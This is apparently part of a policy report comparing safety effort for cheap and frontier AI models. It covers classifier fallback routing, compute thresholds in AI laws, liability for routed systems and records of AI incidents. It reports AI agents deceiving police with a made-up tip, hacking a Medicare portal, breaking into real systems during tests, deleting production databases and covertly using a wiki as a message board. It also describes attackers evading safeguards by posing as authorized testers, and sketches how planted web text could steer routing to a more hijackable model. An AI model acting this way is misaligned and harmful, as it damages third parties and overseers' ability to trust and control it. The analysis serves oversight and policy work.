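Anthropic's routing for Claude Fable 5 goes in the opposite direction. In *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) report that when the model launched in June, automated checks ran on every request and blocked three kinds: those about offensive hacking techniques, those about laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarized reasoning.

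Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback for when a check finds a biology request it should block. The system passes the request to Opus 5, which is capable but has less biological skill and so can't help a malicious user as much. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could give such a user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere.

Using a fallback model doesn't require anyone to work out a user's intentions. Growing a pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon, and a skilled attacker will claim to be working on a vaccine. A refusal would give a vaccine researcher nothing. With a fallback, the researcher and the attacker both get an answer from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous, though the researcher gets a worse answer as a result.

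Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and sent to the weaker Opus 5, because the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the rules that define allowed content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to Opus 5 in August than in June. Most of the improvement was for everyday questions, such as interpreting lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

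Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. For a safeguard against catastrophe, that rate matters more than the 85%. Classifiers can also fail unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously missed, which led it to revise its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

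Anthropic blocks some requests outright instead of sending them to a fallback model, including attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation. The fallback models also have their own classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 run checks on every request and either block a narrow set of risky ones or pass them to a less capable model.

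Those checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. That helps against dangerous requests hidden in attachments, but it could also give an attacker some control over the routing. A web page with a few paragraphs about building malware might trigger a check and move an agent's task to a weaker model, which might be easier to hijack with a planted instruction. Whether this works would depend on the fallback model, and a company could test it by planting similar but harmless text in its own documents.

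The two designs depend on different contrasts between models. OpenAI's needed a model that responded better to distress, and a cheap model could be trained to do that. Anthropic's needs a model with less knowledge of dangerous biology, which gets harder to find as small models such as Haiku 5.5 improve.

### Which models the laws cover

The main laws on advanced models select them mostly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model.

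| Law or measure | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 operations, as a guideline | No threshold | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 operations, as a presumption | No threshold | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
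| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations | No threshold | Report with each new model, incident reports |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million | A published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
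| White House framework | Not public | Not public | Voluntary early access for the government |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The European duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The safety chapter of the code of practice applies only to models with systemic risk.

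A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of training text, counting only the parameters the model uses at a time. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American one, although the model was competitive with the best models of its day. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore build a very capable model that stays below the thresholds, and a small model is even more likely to stay below them.

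Distillation makes training compute a worse guide to a model's capabilities, because a cheap model can learn from an expensive one without repeating its training. The European rules partly address this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

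Popularity matters very little under these laws. In California, a model's status doesn't depend on how many requests it answers. The European Commission can, however, designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, and its criteria include reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This criterion comes closer to the volume argument than anything else in the laws in the table, and a cheap model could easily meet it.

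Releasing a model's weights openly reduces the developer's European paperwork, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk level. The rules on modified models leave a larger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for the result as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 10^24 operations. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it would usually not become the provider of a new model.

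It is harder to tell which models the White House measures focus on. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, that the White House had decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check which models it covers. The government's best-known action did concern top models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

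A later measure applies to companies instead of models. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These auditors could examine the companies' cheap models too. The list includes none of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models process many of the tokens on OpenRouter.

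### Who answers for a system built from several companies' models

Suppose the company with the support tickets routes requests among Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the system tells a customer that two medicines are safe together when they aren't. Anthropic may have duties as a developer under SB 53, but the law doesn't cover the company that assembled the system, or a router operator that has never trained a frontier model. An injured customer can't sue under it either.

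The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it. A company that sells a system under its own name is the system's provider, even if other companies developed every model in it. The model developers must give that company enough documentation to understand the models. The system provider's own duties are heavy only if the system has a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For an ordinary support assistant, the provider mostly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

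Other laws cover liability for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the product and from the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the person can recover the full amount from either one, and the manufacturers divide it between themselves. The directive doesn't cover a model from a volunteer project that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that product.

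The directive covers injuries to people and some damage to their property and data, but not a business's lost records. If a cheap coding agent deletes a company's customer database, the company has to rely on its contracts with the developer, the host and the router operator.

In the United States and Canada, claimants usually start with the business they dealt with. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was at fault.

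To make that argument, the company needs to know which model and version answered and which host ran it. In a routed system, it has to log these details for every request, including any fallback. Without a log, the company would probably bear the loss, since it couldn't show that the wrong answer about the medicines came from Anthropic's model and not from the copy of GLM-5.2 it had fine-tuned the month before.

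### The case for concentrating on the frontier

Most of the detailed scrutiny in these documents and laws applies to the most capable models. Anthropic gives its general reason in *Voluntary commitments*, which describes safeguards in proportion to the risks the company has identified. This is the severity argument, and Fable 5's biology classifiers are an example of it in practice.

Safety work on frontier models can also benefit cheap models later. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to six months, so testing today's flagship for dangerous capabilities gives governments and companies some warning of what cheap models will soon be able to do. Anthropic could also use the rules and training data it wrote for Fable 5's biology classifier to help screen a smaller model with the same skills.

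The strongest outside support comes from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's August report. The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection will fail first in the most capable model, so evaluators should look for rising risk there.

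There are signs that the change is close. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that progress is now too fast for transparency laws alone and that governments should do more.

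### The case against it

METR's October judgement also gives a reason to doubt that the concentrated effort has achieved much. Anthropic's most capable models had probably received more outside scrutiny than any others it made, yet Jurkovic and her co-authors called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. This suggests that the amount of attention a model gets is a poor measure of its safety, though it's hard to argue from this that frontier models need less work.

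The judgement also covers less than a company with a router needs to know. Anthropic's argument about misalignment is mostly about models working inside Anthropic. About eight pages of the report explain why catastrophic harm from internal use would probably be caught, and about one page covers use by customers, which Anthropic considers a less likely source of such harm. A hospital can't use a low risk of catastrophe inside a developer to estimate how often a cheap model will follow an instruction planted in a patient's email.

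Cheap models are also catching up with frontier models, and the developer of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release. Laws with a threshold of 10^26 training operations may not require the developer to do any of that work.

SB 53 would not cover some harms even if every cheap model crossed the compute threshold. The law defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A support model that gives slightly wrong advice about medicines could injure far more than 50 people over a year in separate conversations, none of which would count as a catastrophe.

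## Incidents and misuse in deployed systems

A failure enters the public records of AI incidents only if somebody notices it and makes it public, which is much more likely for some models than for others. Expensive models appear in these records more often than cheap ones, but that may not justify keeping safety effort at the frontier.

### Cases in which the model is known

Many incident records name the agent program but not the model it used. For example, OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026) attributes data breaches, credit card theft and account hijacking to open-source agents such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw can run on cheap or expensive models, so these cases can't be counted toward either tier.

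In the cases below, the model is named. Most come from three pages (*AI agent systems*, *DeepSeek* and *OpenAI models*) of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms.

| Case | Model and tier | What happened | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peer Review", February 2025 | Probably Meta's Llama, open-weight | A Chinese state-linked tool monitored anti-state speech on Western social media | OpenAI |
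| PocketOS, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, frontier | A coding agent deleted the company's production database, which also hurt its car rental customers | The company |
| Startup founder's Mac, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, frontier | An agent deleted most of the files in the founder's home directory | The founder |
| Cybersecurity test, disclosed July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, frontier | The model broke into a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Anthropic |
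| Cybersecurity test, disclosed July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, frontier | The model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Anthropic |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, cheap and closed | The model sent police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic |
| VAPOR PANDA, October 2026 | A DeepSeek model, open-weight, and an unidentified commercial model | A China-linked group broke into at least nine organizations | CrowdStrike, a security company |

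These incidents are a selection, so the number of rows for each tier doesn't show how often that tier causes harm. The types of harm are more informative. Both deletions involved expensive agents with access to things their owners badly needed to keep, and the incident database lists similar cases, including one in which an agent running Opus 5 reset a live database. If a company gives only its best model access to its database, any deletions by AI will come from that model, even if a cheaper model would have caused more with the same access.

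The Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases came from tests of how well the models could attack computer systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in released products. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is a developer's judgement of its own models, and it isn't entirely reassuring, because Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation.

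### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

Anthropic was running an automated test that involved no customers. The model's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't told the model not to submit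 forms.

The tip did no known damage because the police website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police found it in their records only after Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

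Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also began changing its training, and briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies. The company described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, since nothing in the instructions blocked the model. It looks more like the model invented a plausible task and then made up the facts to complete it.

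This case suggests that weak models can do more than minor harm. Haiku 4.5 was a small model from an earlier generation, and Anthropic had judged it well below the level of danger that called for its stronger protections. But lying to the police takes very little capability. The model needed only an internet connection and a loosely worded instruction, and a company could easily give a cheap model both for routine web work.

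The Haiku 4.5 case is much weaker evidence that cheap models behave worse than expensive ones. The same report describes Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. The case may be better evidence of where Anthropic was looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for nine months when it sent the tip, so a search limited to pre-release models would have missed the incident.

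### The breach of the Medicare data portal

A month before the Philadelphia tip, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's public health insurance system. Early on June 19, the agent was researching medical spending, a task somebody at OpenAI had given it. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

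OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

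| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | July 18 | June 19 |
| Time until the developer found it | 72 days | At most 54 days |
| Further time until the developer told the agency | 9 days | At least 29 days |

OpenAI wrote that its review found no sign that the agent had seen individual patients' records, other personal details or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

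The political consequences were much larger than the damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could fine companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. One was to consider changing the criminal law, and the review suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

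Rapid reporting would have helped in this case, since OpenAI had the logs and waited at least four weeks. It would help less with open-weight models, because a developer that never receives the logs can't report what somebody else's copy of its model did. The duty to report would have to fall on the company that runs the copy.

The Medicare case isn't in the first table because OpenAI identified the agent in its email only as "an OpenAI model". The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It was probably fairly capable, given what it did, but that isn't enough to determine its price tier.

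### Which models attackers use

In both of those cases, a model did harm that nobody had asked for. In deliberate misuse, attackers choose the model themselves, so a company's router hardly matters. The attackers' choices still show which models' safeguards get the most use.

Reports on which models people misuse often cover only some of the available models. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, summarizes an Anthropic threat report on the misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus between December 2025 and August 2026 for purposes such as scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. The report covers both cheap and expensive models, but only Anthropic's. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses records that Cisco's security team, Talos, collected from attackers' machines. These machines ran programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, so an attacker who used only a downloaded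 model wouldn't appear in the sample.

CrowdStrike's evidence is better for comparing models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), relying on a WIRED report, says that four groups left their AI systems openly accessible on web servers, so investigators could see which models they used, regardless of developer. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. All four got around the safeguards, often by presenting their attacks as authorized security testing. One compromised at least 15 organizations in a campaign against Argentine health care.

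Four groups are a small sample, and a group careless enough to leave its servers open may also be careless about using a model whose developer keeps logs. More cautious attackers might prefer to run a model themselves.

Other reports do point towards open-weight models. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. The timing doesn't establish how much of the increase DeepSeek caused. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, describes hackers boycotting the main closed models because they are too restricted to be useful for attacks. This conflicts with CrowdStrike's finding, though the two may describe different groups. Safeguards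 could drive away attackers who give up after a refusal and leave those who know how to get around it.

Price probably matters less to attackers than to companies. The AI Incident Database lists a 2024 case in which attackers used stolen credentials to target AI cloud services. Someone who runs a model on another company's account has no financial reason to choose a cheap one.

Some attackers use models from several developers. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign against government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, which it attributes to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. Deepwatch says they used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. People can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so a Claude model may not have been involved. If one was, Anthropic's monitoring would have captured the commands but perhaps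 not the plan behind them. Training either model to refuse more requests might then have done little, because each request could look harmless on its own.

### Why a low count may mean little

The "Peer Review" case shows how easily misuse of an open-weight model can go unseen. OpenAI discovered the surveillance tool, which seems to have run on Llama, because one of the tool's developers used OpenAI's models to debug its code. If the developer had used Llama for debugging too, OpenAI would have had nothing to find, and neither would Meta if the group ran Llama on its own computers.

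The developer of a closed model can search its records after the fact. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to look for models that had reached the open internet. In November 2025 it also disclosed that a reportedly Chinese state-linked group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into about 30 targets. Anthropic detected and blocked the activity. With a downloaded model, nobody has a central record to search or an account to close. A host or a marketplace such as OpenRouter may be able to search the traffic it handles, but not that of people who run the weights themselves.

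The number of recorded incidents in a tier is therefore a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = requests × failure rate × chance that someone notices and publishes

Suppose the records contain 20 incidents involving frontier models and 5 involving cheap ones, and the cheap models answer four times as many requests. If incidents in both tiers are equally likely to be noticed and published, the frontier models fail 16 times as often per request. But if that likelihood is 50% for frontier models and 1% for cheap ones, the true totals are 40 and 500, and the cheap models fail about three times as often per request. No public source gives this likelihood for either tier, and the number of requests is also uncertain because most usage data count tokens.

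The choice of what to study also introduces bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It took 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, and all 21 involved Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.6. This concentration in frontier models may partly reflect METR's purpose, since it collected the cases for a report on frontier risk. Another 18 came from its own tests of models that developers had shared with it. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

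Closed developers' records are incomplete too. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had hijacked the wiki and used it as a message board. The company said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Developers therefore decide for themselves what counts as an incident, so two of them could publish very different numbers for the same behaviour.

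Better sorting of the public records won't fix this, because it can't add cases that nobody reported. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by risk type and severity. The system could also classify cases by price tier, but only where a report names the model.

### What the records can still establish

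Haiku 4.5's false tip shows that a cheap model can deceive a public authority without anyone asking it to, and VAPOR PANDA's nine confirmed break-ins show that an open-weight model can be part of a serious attack. A single case is enough to show that each of these can happen, however many requests the models handled.

The records also show which protections were missing. In both the Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach, the agents could act on live websites, and the developers reviewed their actions weeks later. That weakness has little to do with the price of the model. Anthropic has since described a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier would probably have helped more in the cybersecurity tests than in Philadelphia, where the model was supposed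 to be online.

A single company could compare tiers fairly. Anthropic, for example, sells cheap and expensive models and can search transcripts of both, so it could apply the same monitor to each and divide confirmed incidents by the number of transcripts. It would have to compare similar tasks with similar permissions, since an agent that can delete a database has more chances to do harm than one that tracks parcels. The 481 million transcripts don't provide such a rate, because all four cases Anthropic found came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and the other transcripts are weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in that setting.

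### Whether routing has caused an incident

No incident in these records has been shown to result from a router's choice of model. One title in the AI Incident Database mentions routing, but that incident concerns hidden markers that Claude Code reportedly used to classify customers' custom connections to AI services. The attackers who combined DeepSeek with other tools chose the combination themselves, so that incident wasn't a routing failure either.

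The most similar case may be an attack on Cline, a coding agent. According to the database, someone exploited an automated workflow, built on Claude, that sorted problem reports on GitHub, and then published an unauthorized version of Cline's software. A company might give its cheapest model the job of sorting messages from strangers. But the entry names only Claude, and nothing in it suggests that a router picked the model.

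The lack of cases is weak evidence that routing is safe. A customer who gets a dangerous answer usually sees the product's name, not the model's, so journalists may blame the product. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) considers how an agent's tools, its written reasoning and its developer's training methods can help explain an incident. For a routed system, investigators would also need to know which other models were available and why the router didn't select them.

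Even with those records, they would have to show that another model would have done better. They could run both models many times on the same request and context, starting from the step where the router chose a model. If the cheap model fails 30 times in 100 and the frontier model twice, about 93% of the cheap model's failures are due to the choice of model. If the frontier model instead fails 25 times, the figure is 17%, and the main problem is something else, perhaps the agent's permissions.

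This test works only while both models are still available in the versions the company used. Models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, and Anthropic took more than ten weeks to find the Philadelphia tip in its own logs. A company that discovered a failure that late might well have switched to a different cheap model, and if a host had since changed or withdrawn the old one, nobody could run the test.
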